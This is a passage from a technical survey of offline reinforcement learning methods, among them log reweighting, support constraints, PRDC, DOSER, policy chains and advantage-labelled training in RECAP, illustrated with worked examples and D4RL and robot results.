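| α = 0.1 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The weighted log appears to improve as the policy gets worse. A larger log doesn't fix this, because winning flips still make up a quarter of it. Subtracting the value of the starting state doesn't fix it either, because every episode starts in the same state.

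The critic can't correct the mistake if it also trains on the weighted data. At α = 0.2 it would train on almost only winning flips and value the gamble at 0.99. A critic that samples the log evenly would learn the correct values, 0.5 for the gamble and 0.6 for the sure payment, but a KL penalty that uses the weighted data as its reference would still pull the policy towards the gamble. The policy would then choose the sure payment more often than the gamble only if τ were below about 0.08. If the penalty used the original log as its reference, the policy would choose the sure payment more often at any τ.

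Medical records are vulnerable to this problem because survival depends partly on chance and on how ill the patient was. In the earlier hospital example, where doctors mostly treated the severely ill, keeping only the survivors' records would lower the share of treated patients in the log from 50% to 43%. Under a policy cloned from those records, 70.3% of patients would survive, compared with 71.25% under one cloned from the whole log.

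Hong and colleagues also tested weighting on three classic control tasks in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. Weighted CQL still beat ordinary CQL, so weighting can help despite mild randomness. However, small disturbances at many steps tend to average out over an episode, so the test provides little evidence about tasks in which a single chance event determines the return.

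### What the discarded data was for

Weighting also reduces coverage. Hong and colleagues compared ordinary offline learners across their logs and found that performance rose with the log's average return up to a point, then fell. They suspect the logs with the highest returns covered too few states and actions. This fits the earlier finding that adding failures to an expert log can help a critic.

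Filtering has the most severe effect because it removes records. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, IQL trained on the top 10% of episodes never reached the goal in any of six AntMaze tasks. On nine D4RL locomotion logs, they tried keeping between 1% and 75% of the data, and about 50% worked best. Even then, IQL's average score rose only from 75.8 to 77.2. A learner can instead keep poor records and give the policy a label for their quality.

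Weighting only the policy's training avoids much of the loss, because the critic still learns from the whole log. On the six AntMaze tasks, Yue and colleagues' weights raised IQL's average success rate from 61% to 65% when the critic sampled the log evenly. When the critic used the weights too, the rate fell to 24%, with no successes in the four larger mazes. The researchers suspect the critic's estimates become unstable because the weighted data differs too much from what the current policy would do.

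Weighting only the imitation penalty is also risky. With return-based weights, this lowered TD3+BC's average on the running robots from 74.2 to 67.6. The penalty hardly restrained the policy on records with low weights, but the critic still pushed the policy towards overrated actions in those states. Applying the weights to the critic's push as well raised the average to 78.6.

### Weighting individual records

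Weighting whole episodes can't separate good decisions from bad ones within an episode. Suppose one operator reaches quickly for the mug, for a reward of 1, and then fumbles the grip, for a reward of 0. Another reaches slowly, for a reward of 0, and then grips well, for a reward of 1. Both episodes have a return of 1, so return weighting treats them equally, and the average return of the reweighted log is still 1.

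Yue and colleagues weight each record by its own advantage, which they estimate as

A = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V is the average later reward in the log. In the example, V is 1 at the start and 0.5 once the arm reaches the mug. The quick reach therefore has an advantage of 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the slow reach has 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The good grip also has 0.5 and the fumble −0.5. Subtracting the lowest advantage gives the good decisions a weight of 1 and the bad ones a weight of 0. A policy that copies this log does both parts well and earns 2.

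Reweighting the log with any non-negative weight that increases with the true advantage provably gives a behaviour policy at least as good as the original. Within each state, such weights shift probability towards better actions, so by the performance-difference lemma the return can't fall. In practice, the method repeats the reweighting three to five times, each time re-estimating V on the reweighted log and multiplying the new weights by the old ones.

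The theorem uses true advantages, but the estimate for each record depends on a single outcome, so luck can still distort the weights. In the coin-flip example, one round gives winning flips a weight of 1, sure payments 0.6 and losing flips 0. The gamble's average weight is 0.5, which is correct, and its share of the log falls from 50% to 45%. After five rounds of multiplication, the sure payment's weight is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, while a winning flip still has a weight of 1. The gamble then makes up 87% of the log, so repeated reweighting brings back the problem that a single round avoids.

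The method did well in D4RL's running tasks, where luck of this kind matters little. Across nine logs, with 15 training runs each, it raised the average score from 53.0 to 76.0 for cloning, from 74.2 to 81.6 for TD3+BC and from 75.8 to 80.9 for IQL. In a separate comparison, TD3+BC scored 78.7 when whole episodes were weighted by advantage. Episode weighting still did better on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, scoring 97.7 against the method's 83.3. That log combines episodes from two policies of different quality, so an episode's return is a good guide to the quality of each action in it.

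Because this method scores single records, it also works when the log doesn't show which records belong to the same episode. With a random half of the records missing, it still improved TD3+BC's average score from 71.9 to 79.2. But it needs actions that vary in quality. On purely random logs, TD3+BC averaged about 6 with or without a simpler version of the method that used episode returns.

### Logs with varied starting points

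Driving records often begin wherever someone switched on the recorder, so a mediocre driver who starts near the destination may get a high return. Advantage weighting should correct for this, but it requires estimating each starting state's value from a limited number of episodes, which are often incomplete.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by learning a weight for each record without using episode returns. Unlike the weights based on a trusted set, these need no checked examples. Training maximises the average weighted reward, but penalises any difference between the weight of a record and the weight of the state it leads to. A high-reward record near the destination therefore can't have a large weight unless the records that follow it do too. A second penalty keeps the weighted log close to the original, so that a few rare records don't dominate.

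The method was tested on 72 imbalanced logs. On the 32 with varied starting states, it beat both filtering and advantage weighting, and it did best when its training began with samples drawn by advantage weighting. On another 32 with similar starting states, the learned weights alone were no better than advantage weighting. The other eight logs had only 50,000 records each, a twentieth of the usual size. On these, the method clearly helped CQL, but IQL and TD3+BC did about as well with advantage weighting as with the method. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and its training enforces the link between records only approximately.

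### Reducing the pull of distant bad actions

Even a record with a low weight can distort a policy if its action is far from the good ones. *CAWR* (corruption-averse advantage-weighted regression; Hu, 2025) studies this problem in weighted-cloning methods such as IQL. "Corruption" here means poor actions, not false records.

Suppose 40% of the logged actions in a state are good, with a value of 0 and a weight of 2, and 60% are poor, with a value of 10 and a weight of 0.5. Squared error leads to the weighted average:

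(0.6 × 0.5 × 10) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 2.7

The policy then takes an action that is neither good nor common in the log. CAWR replaces squared error with a loss that grows more slowly with distance. With absolute error, the solution is the weighted median, which is 0 here because the good actions have 73% of the total weight. If poor actions made up 85% of the log, they would have most of the weight and the median would be 10, which is worse than the weighted average, which would be 5.9.

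For this reason, CAWR also samples records with high advantages more often when training the policy, but samples evenly when training the critic, as in Yue and colleagues' method. Hu proves that the best combination of settings is at least as good as ordinary weighted cloning. This guarantee is weak because one possible setting leaves the sampling unchanged.

In the experiments, most of the improvement came from the sampling. On Hopper's medium log with advantages estimated beforehand, the squared-error loss scored 59.1 and the absolute-error loss 61.3. One sampling rule raised these scores to 84.4 and 87.1. Another loss, which almost ignores distant actions, dropped from 76.2 to 47.3 under the same rule, so changes to the loss and the sampling don't always work well together. The scores are somewhat inflated because Hu reports the best result reached during training.

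## Loosening or moving the constraint

Reweighting a log changes which behaviour the learner is pushed to imitate, but the imitation penalty usually stays equally strong in every state. This is a problem when the logged behaviour is consistent in some states and varied in others. In an example from Singh and colleagues, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but when merging onto a motorway, some are quick and safe while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A learner should copy the drivers closely at the light but choose among their behaviours when merging.

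Their maze of hallways and rooms, described earlier, is an extreme case. The behaviour policy headed straight for the goal in the hallways, but in the rooms about 80% of its moves went directly away from the exit. If the other four actions shared the remaining 20% equally, the wrong move was 16 times as common as the right one. Under a KL penalty, the learned policy then prefers the right move to the wrong one only if the right move's value is higher by more than τ·log 16, or about 2.77τ. The only reward is 1 at the goal, and one wrong step in a room delays reaching it only slightly, so the two values are close and τ has to be very small. With such a weak penalty, the critic's errors can make the policy move into the hallway walls.

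### Measuring uneven variety

Singh and colleagues measure this unevenness by differential concentrability:

C_diff = average of [√(D(s₁)/d_log(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/d_log(s₂))]²

Here s₁ and s₂ are two independent draws from the states the learned policy visits, D(s) is the learned policy's divergence from the behaviour policy in state s, and d_log(s) is the share of the log in state s.

The hallways can be treated as one state and the rooms as another, each making up half of the log and half of the policy's visits. A policy that always makes the right move has a divergence of 0 in the hallways and log 20, or about 3, in the rooms. Half of all pairs combine a hallway with a room and contribute 3/0.5 = 6 each, so C_diff is 3. A policy with a divergence of 1.5 in both places departs as far from the log on average, but its C_diff is 0. If the rooms made up only 10% of the log, C_diff for the first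 policy would rise to 15, because departing from the log is riskier where there are few records.

The theorem described earlier, which limits the gain possible with any single penalty strength, uses this measure. The possible loss relative to the behaviour policy includes a term proportional to √C_diff. The theorem assumes one strength for all states, so the limit might not apply to a constraint that varies by state.

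### Staying within the log without matching it

The penalties described so far are distribution constraints, which push the policy to match the logged frequencies of actions. A support constraint only requires the policy to choose actions that occur in the log. In the mug example, it would allow the arm to use the handle grip every time, although operators used it in only 5% of attempts, and would still forbid lifting from underneath, which nobody tried. How much a support constraint restricts the policy depends on the state. It has the same effect as a distribution constraint in a hallway where every logged move is the same, but is much looser in a room where the logged moves vary, because the policy can choose any of them regardless of how often each was logged.

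Changing the divergence is one way to move from the first kind of constraint to the second. An f-divergence averages a function f of the ratio π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) over the logged actions. For KL the function is x·log x, and for the chi-squared divergence it is (x − 1)². Suppose f is zero for ratios up to 20 and rises steeply after that. The policy can then use the handle in every attempt, because 100% is 20 times its logged share of 5%, but it can't raise an action with a logged share of 0.1% much above 2%. Singh and colleagues note that some earlier methods used asymmetric f-divergences to approximate a support constraint. The limit on the ratio still has to be chosen, and a generous limit lets the critic's errors about rare actions affect the policy more.

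Singh and colleagues' own method, CQL (ReDS), changes which values CQL lowers. Because ordinary CQL raises the values of logged actions in proportion to their frequency, a common bad action gets a large boost. ReDS trains an extra policy, ρ, to imitate the worst of the logged behaviour. It does this by weighted cloning with the sign reversed, giving each action the weight exp(−advantage/temperature). Half of the lowering then applies to actions from the learned policy and half to actions from ρ, which cancels much of the boost to common bad actions. The correction to an action's value after one update is

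−α · [(π(a|s) + ρ(a|s)) / (2·π_β(a|s)) − 1]

In the mug example, with α = 1, a temperature of 1 and a policy that uses the handle 42% of the time, ReDS lowers the handle's value from 4 to 0.8, while ordinary CQL lowers it to −3.4. ReDS raises the rim's value from 1 to 1.2, while ordinary CQL raises it to 1.6. The handle still ends up lowest, so ReDS loosens the constraint without removing it. For an action with no records, π_β is zero and the correction has no limit, so the policy still can't use that action.

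### What ReDS achieved

In the maze, where tuned versions of CQL and AWR got stuck, ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts. Singh and colleagues then made new logs for two AntMaze tasks. In the "noisy" logs, the randomness of the actions varied across the maze, and in the "biased" ones the behaviour policy tended towards different actions in different regions. The table gives the scores.

| Maze and log | IQL | CQL | CQL (ReDS) |
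|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 44 | 55 | 73 |
| Medium, biased | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| Large, noisy | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Large, biased | 41 | 50 | 45 |

ReDS clearly helped on the noisy logs but not on the biased ones, where plain CQL still scored higher in the large maze. This fits the explanation, because the noisy logs were more uneven. The researchers measured unevenness by how much the divergence between a CQL policy and the behaviour policy varied across states, and its standard deviation was 18 for the noisy logs and 9 for the biased ones. But each score averages only three training runs, and the researchers picked the best policy from each run by testing policies in the maze.

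The same pattern appeared when a robot arm learned from camera images. On a sorting task with fairly even data, CQL succeeded in 31.2% of attempts and ReDS in 31.4%. On a harder version with much more uneven data, CQL's success rate fell to 6.1% and ReDS's to 23.1%. When the task was to pick up an object and place it in a tray, CQL succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, ReDS in 15.1% and the behaviour policy in 4%.

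Two earlier methods that also aim for a support constraint, BEAR and EDAC, scored 0 on all four maze logs. Aiming to stay within the log is therefore not enough to make a method work, and the details of how it trains matter a great deal.

On six ordinary D4RL logs from running robots, ReDS averaged 91.7 and CQL 87.3, which Singh and colleagues describe as similar. This fits their view that D4RL's logs vary too little from state to state to separate the two kinds of constraint. For D4RL's AntMaze logs, the standard deviation of the divergence was only 2. Even the mixed logs come from policies trained by algorithms that keep the randomness of actions about the same in every state. People don't behave like that, so distribution constraints' good results on D4RL may not carry over to logs of human driving or robot operation.

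### Choosing a better action to imitate

Other methods keep TD3+BC's squared error but change its target. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose PRDC, which lets the policy borrow actions from similar states. It takes the policy's action in a state, searches the whole log for the nearest state-action pair, and pulls the policy towards the action in that pair. The distance to a logged pair (ŝ, â) is

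√(β²·‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖π(s) − â‖²)

where β sets how much a difference between states matters.

Suppose the state is a position on a line, and the log contains a left move (−1) at position 2 and a right move (+1) at position 1. The policy currently outputs +0.5 at position 2. With β = 1, the left move is 1.5 away and the right move about 1.12, so the penalty pulls the policy towards +1. With β = 5, the left move is still 1.5 away but the right move is about 5.02 away, so the penalty pulls the policy towards −1. A very large β therefore turns PRDC into TD3+BC, and a β near zero allows any action that occurs anywhere in the log.

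PRDC's pull depends on the policy's current action, so it avoids the averaging problem of squared error. In the earlier example of drivers passing an obstacle on either side, if the policy already steers slightly to the right, PRDC pulls it further right. The critic determines the initial direction.

Ran and colleagues tested this on a line of 102 cells with a reward only at the right-hand end. In their hardest log, every move from an even position went left, as did 99% of moves from odd positions. TD3+BC and BEAR failed, while PRDC learned to move right everywhere, including from the even positions, where the log has no moves to the right. The test suits the method unusually well because a step to the right has the same effect in every cell. Near a cliff edge or a wall, the best action in one state can be disastrous in the next.

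The theory has the same weakness. Ran and colleagues bound the gap between PRDC's policy and the best one, assuming that behaviour and dynamics change smoothly. But the bound includes the distance between the best actions and the behaviour policy's actions, so it remains large when the log is weak. The bound reaches zero only if we also assume that the log pairs the right action with some sufficiently similar state.

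On D4RL, PRDC's gains over TD3+BC were large where the data was weak. Across the three running robots, the average score rose from 7.0 with TD3+BC to 19.6 with PRDC on random logs, from 63.8 to 83.0 on medium logs, and from 99.6 to 105.0 on medium-expert logs. In the two medium AntMaze tasks, TD3+BC scored 0 and PRDC about 80. On Hopper's medium log, PRDC worked well with values of β from 1 to 5, but not with 0.1 or 1,000. The method needs a compact description of the state, because distances between camera images are a poor measure of whether two situations are alike.

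*Adaptive Advantage-Guided Policy Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces A2PR, which uses the critic to choose the action the policy is pulled towards. A2PR trains a generator to imitate only the logged actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold. For each record, A2PR compares the logged action with a generated one and pulls the policy towards whichever has the higher advantage.

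With the mug log and a threshold of 0, the generator learns only from the body and handle grips, which are better than the operators' average, and produces them in the ratio 5 to 1. The rim disappears from the imitation targets, and the handle's share rises from 5% to 21%. Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact advantages, the improved target policy is at least as good as the original behaviour policy. They also report good results on logs that are 99% random data.

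If neither candidate passes the threshold, A2PR sets the target to the policy's own action, so the penalty is zero and only the critic guides the policy in that state. This could be dangerous, because Yue and colleagues found that weakening the penalty on poor records while keeping the critic's influence at full strength lowered TD3+BC's scores.

A more direct way to handle uneven logs is to set the penalty strength separately for each state. SSAR (selective state-adaptive regularisation) adjusts the strength according to the quality of the data at each state. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports averages on nine D4RL logs of 89.1 for SSAR and 75.3 for TD3+BC, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the strength by state.

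### Accepting some unlogged actions

All of these methods draw their targets from logged actions or close imitations of them. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) proposes DOSER, which also rewards some actions that the log lacks. DOSER trains two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data. One learns the logged actions in each state and the other the logged states. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it and uses the first model to restore the original. The restoration error tends to be larger for actions unlike those in the log, so DOSER treats an action with a large error as unlogged. The cut-off is a percentile of the errors on the logged actions. At the 95th percentile, for example, 5% of the logged actions would count as unlogged.

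A further network predicts the state to which an unlogged action would lead. DOSER accepts the action if that state resembles the logged ones and has at least as high a value as the state that would follow the best of ten typical logged actions. Training then moves the critic's estimate for an accepted action towards

η · [Q(best logged action) + V(predicted next state) − V(next state after the best logged action)]

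where η is a scaling factor. For a rejected action, it moves the estimate towards the lowest value possible in the task.

If the network correctly predicts that lifting the mug from underneath leaves it in the gripper, DOSER can learn a grip that no operator used and so exceed the in-sample optimum, the best that logged actions allow. But the network was not trained on this lift. If it wrongly predicts a familiar and valuable state, the action passes both tests, and the extrapolation error has moved from the critic into the prediction. The bonus also ignores any difference in immediate reward, so it treats an unlogged action that wastes energy to reach an equally good state the same as an efficient one.

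Wang and colleagues prove that the critic's updates converge to a single set of values. They also bound how far the policy can fall short of the best one. This bound depends on the errors of the prediction network and of the test for unlogged actions. They report that DOSER's advantage over earlier methods was greatest on suboptimal logs.

### Moving the reference policy

Instead of loosening the penalty, a learner can move the reference policy that the penalty pulls towards. Hu and colleagues do this with the repeated KL-penalised update mentioned earlier, which they call conservative policy iteration. It starts with the behaviour policy as the reference, and each round re-estimates the critic before improving the policy. If the updates are exact, actions absent from the log keep zero probability.

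With A possible actions and a suitable τ, Hu and colleagues prove that after t rounds

V*(s) − V_t(s) ≤ [1/(1 − γ)²] · √(2·log A / t)

where V* is the in-sample optimal value. The theorem shows where the process ends up but says little about how soon. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, and the bound falls below 10 only after 278 rounds.

The proof also uses a rate from a result for a uniform starting policy. When training starts from the behaviour policy instead, the standard analysis replaces log A with the logarithm of 1 over the best action's logged share. If the handle made up 0.5% of the mug log, this term would be 5.3 instead of 1.1, and the same guarantee would take nearly five times as many rounds. The logged frequencies no longer limit the final policy, but they still affect how many rounds it takes to reach it.

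The method performed poorly when Hu and colleagues ran it with no penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. The neural network is trained for only a few steps in each round, so it doesn't solve the penalised problem exactly, and the policy gives some probability to unlogged actions. Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so these errors add up. Hu and colleagues therefore split the penalty, giving a share w to the moving reference and 1 − w to the behaviour policy.

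This repair brings back part of the original limit. With a fixed critic, each round gives

new π ∝ (old π)^w · π_β^(1−w) · exp(Q/τ)

If the rounds continue until the policy stops changing, the old and new policies are the same, and solving for π gives

π ∝ π_β · exp(Q / [τ·(1 − w)])

That is the ordinary KL-penalised policy with a strength of τ(1 − w) instead of τ. In the mug example with τ = 1, the handle's share is 42% after an ordinary penalised update, but it settles at 89% with w = 0.5 and at 99% with w = 0.7, the two values that Hu and colleagues mostly use. With w = 0.1, their policies learned quickly but stopped at a lower level. With w = 0.9, they improved for a while and sometimes ended badly.

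A variant trains two policies and uses whichever has the higher estimated value as the reference for both. Across six AntMaze tasks, the basic method averaged 69.3, the variant 73.1 and TD3+BC 27.3. However, the calculation above suggests that a fixed reference with a suitably weaker penalty could produce some of the gain.

### Replacing poor actions during training

*Proximal Action Replacement* addresses the ceiling described earlier by moving the reference for only some of the records. In each training batch, the method removes the records with the lowest critic values and substitutes actions from the learned policy. The critic still trains on the original log.

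The paper shows that substituting actions without restraint is unstable. The critic's training error fell at first and then rose in sharp spikes. The method therefore has three safeguards:

- It replaces actions only after a warm-up period, and only while the critic's error is below a set multiple of its recent average.
- The new actions come from a slowly updated copy of the policy, which changes less from step to step.
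- The replaced share grows gradually, from zero to 30% or 50% of the batch.

The error check can detect a sudden breakdown in training, but it can miss a critic that fits the log well and still overrates actions outside it. Ranking records by critic value is also crude, because a low value may reflect either a poor action or a sensible action in a bad situation, such as a robot recovering from a stumble. Removing low-value records therefore leaves the policy with fewer examples of how to act in those situations.

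In the earlier squared-error example, the best action is (0, 0) and the logged actions average (2, 2). If the method replaces a random share p of the targets with the policy's own action, those targets no longer pull on the policy once it settles, so the solution is the same as if the critic's weight were λ/(1 − p). With λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the policy settles at (0.67, 0.67) instead of (1, 1). Removing the worst records first, as the method does, would raise the ceiling further but not eliminate it.

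On nine D4RL logs, action replacement raised the average score of TD3+BC from 75.3 to 83.2, of IQL from 77.0 to 82.0 and of SSAR from 89.1 to 90.9. Removing the low-valued records without adding new actions raised TD3+BC to 78.7, so the new actions account for a little over half of its gain. Nearly half of TD3+BC's total gain came from one log, Hopper's medium-replay, where its score rose from 60.9 to 95.8. In four AntMaze tasks, replacement raised IQL's average from 57.1 to 70.8 but TD3+BC's only from 0.2 to 1.9. The paper attributes the small gain partly to the failure of TD3+BC's critic in these mazes, which leaves the policy without better actions to use as replacements.

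The next table compares three of the methods with TD3+BC. The papers use the same published scores for TD3+BC, and each number is an average over the three running robots.

| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 63.8 | 62.4 | 99.6 |
| TD3+BC with action replacement | 67.3 | 76.2 | 106.2 |
| Conservative policy iteration | 82.9 | 82.7 | 104.0 |
| PRDC | 83.0 | 82.4 | 105.0 |

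All three improve most on the logs with the most poor behaviour. Conservative policy iteration and PRDC have almost identical scores, even though the first moves the reference and the second uses actions from nearby states. Both tie the policy less tightly to the logged action in each state, and that may matter more than how they do it.

### One large step or several small ones

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues tested directly whether moving the reference helps. They split one TD3+BC update into a chain of policies. The first stays close to the logged actions, each later policy stays close to the one before it, and only the last controls the robot. They divide the total step size T, half of TD3+BC's λ, equally among the policies, so each policy in a chain of four has a step of T/4.

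With squared error, several small steps can lead to a different action from one large step, which was not the case with the KL penalty in the earlier single-state example. Choi and colleagues give an example with value −½(x² + 2y²), starting from (1, 1). One step of size h leads to (1/(1 + h), 1/(1 + 2h)), and two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step reaches 1/4 in the first coordinate only if h = 3, which makes the second 1/7. A chain of steps can therefore produce policies that no setting of the ordinary penalty can, although they aren't necessarily better.

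The experiment covered the nine D4RL logs and 18 step sizes described earlier. The table gives the mean scores.

| Policies in the chain | T up to 1.5 | T from 1.5 to 10 | T above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

In the middle range, the chain of four policies nearly doubled TD3+BC's score, but a matched control doesn't support attributing the gain to each policy having a better reference than the log. Choi and colleagues trained another four policies with the same small steps and number of updates, but tied the last three to the first policy instead of to their predecessors. Relative to this control, re-centring on the predecessor changed the mean score by −0.73 (95% interval −10.6 to 8.1). The effect ranged from +24.9 on Hopper's medium log to −32.8 on HalfCheetah's expert log, so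 moving the reference matters for particular tasks but gave no average benefit.

The critic is a better explanation. Only the first policy supplies the actions in the critic's targets, and in a chain of four it takes a quarter of the total step. The first policy and its critic are therefore the same as TD3+BC with a penalty four times as strong. Across the middle range, the first policy's steps run from about 0.6 to 2.5, close to TD3+BC's best setting of 1.5. It averaged 70.4 in that range, about three-quarters of the way from TD3+BC's 41.9 to the last policy's 79.6. The later policies added 9.1 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 23.6.

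Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from comparing a cautious critic with a much less cautious one at the same nominal step size. The two methods score much closer together when both have sensible settings. Choi and colleagues chose the best T on two of the robots and tested it on the third. The chain of four averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8. The chain was 17.1 points ahead on Hopper and 8.9 behind on HalfCheetah.

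Separating the policy that trains the critic from the policy that acts is still useful. The last policy in the chain moved further from the logged actions than the first, but its actions never entered the critic's targets, so their errors couldn't build up from state to state. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* takes this separation further with a method that improves the policy only once. Chains can also help when the critic doesn't depend on the policy. With IQL's critic and one way of extracting the policy, longer chains raised the average score at intermediate step sizes, but with weighted cloning they ruined policies on two expert logs where a single step worked well.

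### What each method relies on

These methods rely more on the critic as they rely less on the logged data, and some make further assumptions. The table lists the differences.

| Method | What the policy stays close to | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | The average logged action in each state | The logged behaviour |
| CQL (ReDS) | Any logged action in the same state | The critic's ranking of logged actions |
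| A2PR | Logged or generated actions with a high advantage | The ranking and the generator |
| PRDC | Logged actions from similar states | The critic and the measure of similarity |
| Conservative policy iteration, action replacement | Its own recent version and the log | The critic throughout training |
| DOSER | Logged actions and promising unlogged ones | The critic, the predicted next states and the test for unlogged actions |

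EDAC is at the far end of this range because it has no imitation penalty and relies on disagreement among many critics. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 93.5 on the nine logs in the earlier table, more than any method listed there. But it also scored 0 in five of six AntMaze tasks, and in Yang and colleagues' tests it failed almost completely when the log contained false next states. With a strong critic, the policy can do well almost regardless of the behaviour in the log, but it has no imitation penalty to fall back on if the critic is damaged.

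The earlier example of the loose handle, which the critic overrates, shows the same tradeoff. A strong KL penalty kept the policy almost as good as the operators, but a policy bound only by a support constraint would always use the loose handle and earn 0. Using the handle is a logged action, so a test for unlogged actions would not catch the critic's mistake either.

Hidden reasons for decisions are harder still to guard against, because they mislead the critic about common actions. In the earlier hospital example, doctors often gave the treatment and often withheld it, so every method in the table that follows its critic could stop treating. More patients would then die than under a policy that simply imitated the doctors. A tighter constraint therefore does less harm with records like these, although loosening it makes sense for a robot whose log records everything that matters.

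## Training policies on labels of action quality

Another approach keeps every record, rather than discarding poor ones or giving them little weight, and trains the policy with a label for the quality of each action as an extra input. After training, the policy receives the label for good actions along with each observation, so it produces the kind of action that had this label in the log.

Decision Transformer (2021) popularised a version of this idea. It trains a sequence model to predict each logged action from the recent states and actions and the return over the rest of the episode. After training, the user gives the model a high target return.

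This method has trouble with stitching. In the earlier example, one operator reaches quickly for the mug but fumbles the grip, another reaches slowly but grips well, and each earns 1 for the part done well. If a policy's only inputs are the current state and the return still to be earned, and the user asks for 1, it reaches quickly half the time. After a quick reach, the remaining return is 0, so the policy copies the fumble. After a slow reach, the remaining return is still 1, so it copies the good grip and again earns 1 in total. If the user asks for 2, the network has to extrapolate, because no first move in the log has that label.

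Later variants tried to fix this. Q-learning Decision Transformer (2023) replaces logged returns with learned values, and Elastic Decision Transformer (2023) uses less of the recent history when that history went badly. Labelling each action by its advantage solves the example directly. Only the quick reach and the good grip have positive advantages, so a policy conditioned on positive advantage does both.

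### Why asking for good actions reweights the log

Suppose each record has a label that is either "good" or "bad". By Bayes' rule, the logged actions with the label "good" in state s have the distribution

π_β(a|s, good) = π_β(a|s) · P(good|s, a) / P(good|s)

A policy conditioned on a label is the behaviour policy with each action's probability weighted by the action's chance of getting that label. If that chance rises with the action's advantage, the conditioned policy's return is at least as high as the behaviour policy's, for the same reason as when training weights the records.

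In the earlier mug log, 70% of grips were by the rim (value 1), 25% by the body (2) and 5% by the handle (4), for an average value of 1.40. If "good" means better than average, the body and handle grips qualify, and their average value is 2.33. If "good" requires an advantage above 1, only the handle grips qualify, and the average is 4.

Guidance can strengthen the label's effect after training. It needs a policy that has also learned to act without a label, and it exaggerates the difference between the two:

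π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) · [π_β(a|s, good) / π_β(a|s)]^g ∝ π_β(a|s) · P(good|s, a)^g

The guidance strength is g, and g = 1 gives the ordinary labelled policy. If P(good|s, a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), the last factor is proportional to exp(g·Q), which is the weight in the KL solution with τ = 1/g. Stronger guidance then acts like a weaker KL penalty. But if the label depends only on whether an action passes a cut-off, the probabilities are 0 or 1, so raising them to the power g changes nothing and the cut-off determines how selective the policy is.

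If learning were exact, a policy conditioned on the label "good" would be the same as one cloned only from the records labelled "good". Keeping the bad records can therefore help only by improving what a network learns from limited data, or by providing the contrast that guidance uses.

### RECAP and its robots

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence use a procedure called RECAP to apply advantage labels to a large robot model. It is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

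RECAP first trains a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The reward is −1 for each step and a large negative constant for a failure, so in successful episodes the value is minus the number of steps still needed. RECAP fits the value function to the returns of the logged episodes, which avoids the extrapolation error that Q-learning incurs when it estimates the values of unlogged actions. However, the resulting values reflect the behaviour that produced the data, not the improved policy.

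During fine-tuning, the advantage compares predictions made 50 steps apart. If the predicted time to completion falls from 400 steps to 330, the advantage is 400 − 330 − 50 = +20, because the prediction fell by 70 steps in 50. If it falls only to 380, the advantage is −30. Advantages above a cut-off become the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest become "Advantage: negative", which the policy receives with its instruction. About 30% of the demonstrations count as positive in pretraining, as do about 40% of the robot's own attempts later. Training omits the label 30% of the time to allow classifier-free guidance.

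The robot then attempts the task, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes. RECAP labels every correction positive because it assumes that experts correct well. It retrains the value function and the policy on all the data for the task, and can repeat the cycle. Each round starts again from the pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift.

The experiments used two-armed robots. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it increases with both speed and reliability. The table compares the final model with the same model before it practised.

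| Task | New attempts | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after an initial drop |

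Success rates ended above 90% on every task except varied laundry. These improvements came from newly collected data. The comparison model had already been trained on labelled old demonstrations and then on ordinary demonstrations of the task. It also outperformed a model fine-tuned without labelled pretraining, which is the result relevant to learning from a fixed log. Practice adds the robot's own mistakes and expert demonstrations of how to recover from them, which a fixed log lacks. The T-shirt result shows that practice can help without corrections, but the other tasks don't separate the effect of practice from that of corrections.

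Another experiment compared methods trained on the same data from the T-shirt task. Weighted cloning (AWR) produced a policy with a reasonable success rate, but it worked slowly and had far lower throughput than RECAP's. This suggests that a policy can learn more from the same records when they are labelled than when they are weighted. However, AWR started from a model without labelled pretraining, and the paper doesn't include a policy cloned only from the positive records.

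RECAP also removed a specific fault in shirt folding, and after two rounds of practice the robot left the collar facing up in 97% of attempts. According to the paper's main text, this needed no human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from its own attempts.

### Better labels and a policy that uses them

A quality label helps only if it is accurate and the policy responds to it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALIGN* that both conditions can fail in systems like RECAP. Subtracting one value estimate from another adds their errors, and near the cut-off a small error can flip the label. The policy receives the label as text, which must pass through the language part of the network before it affects the robot arm.

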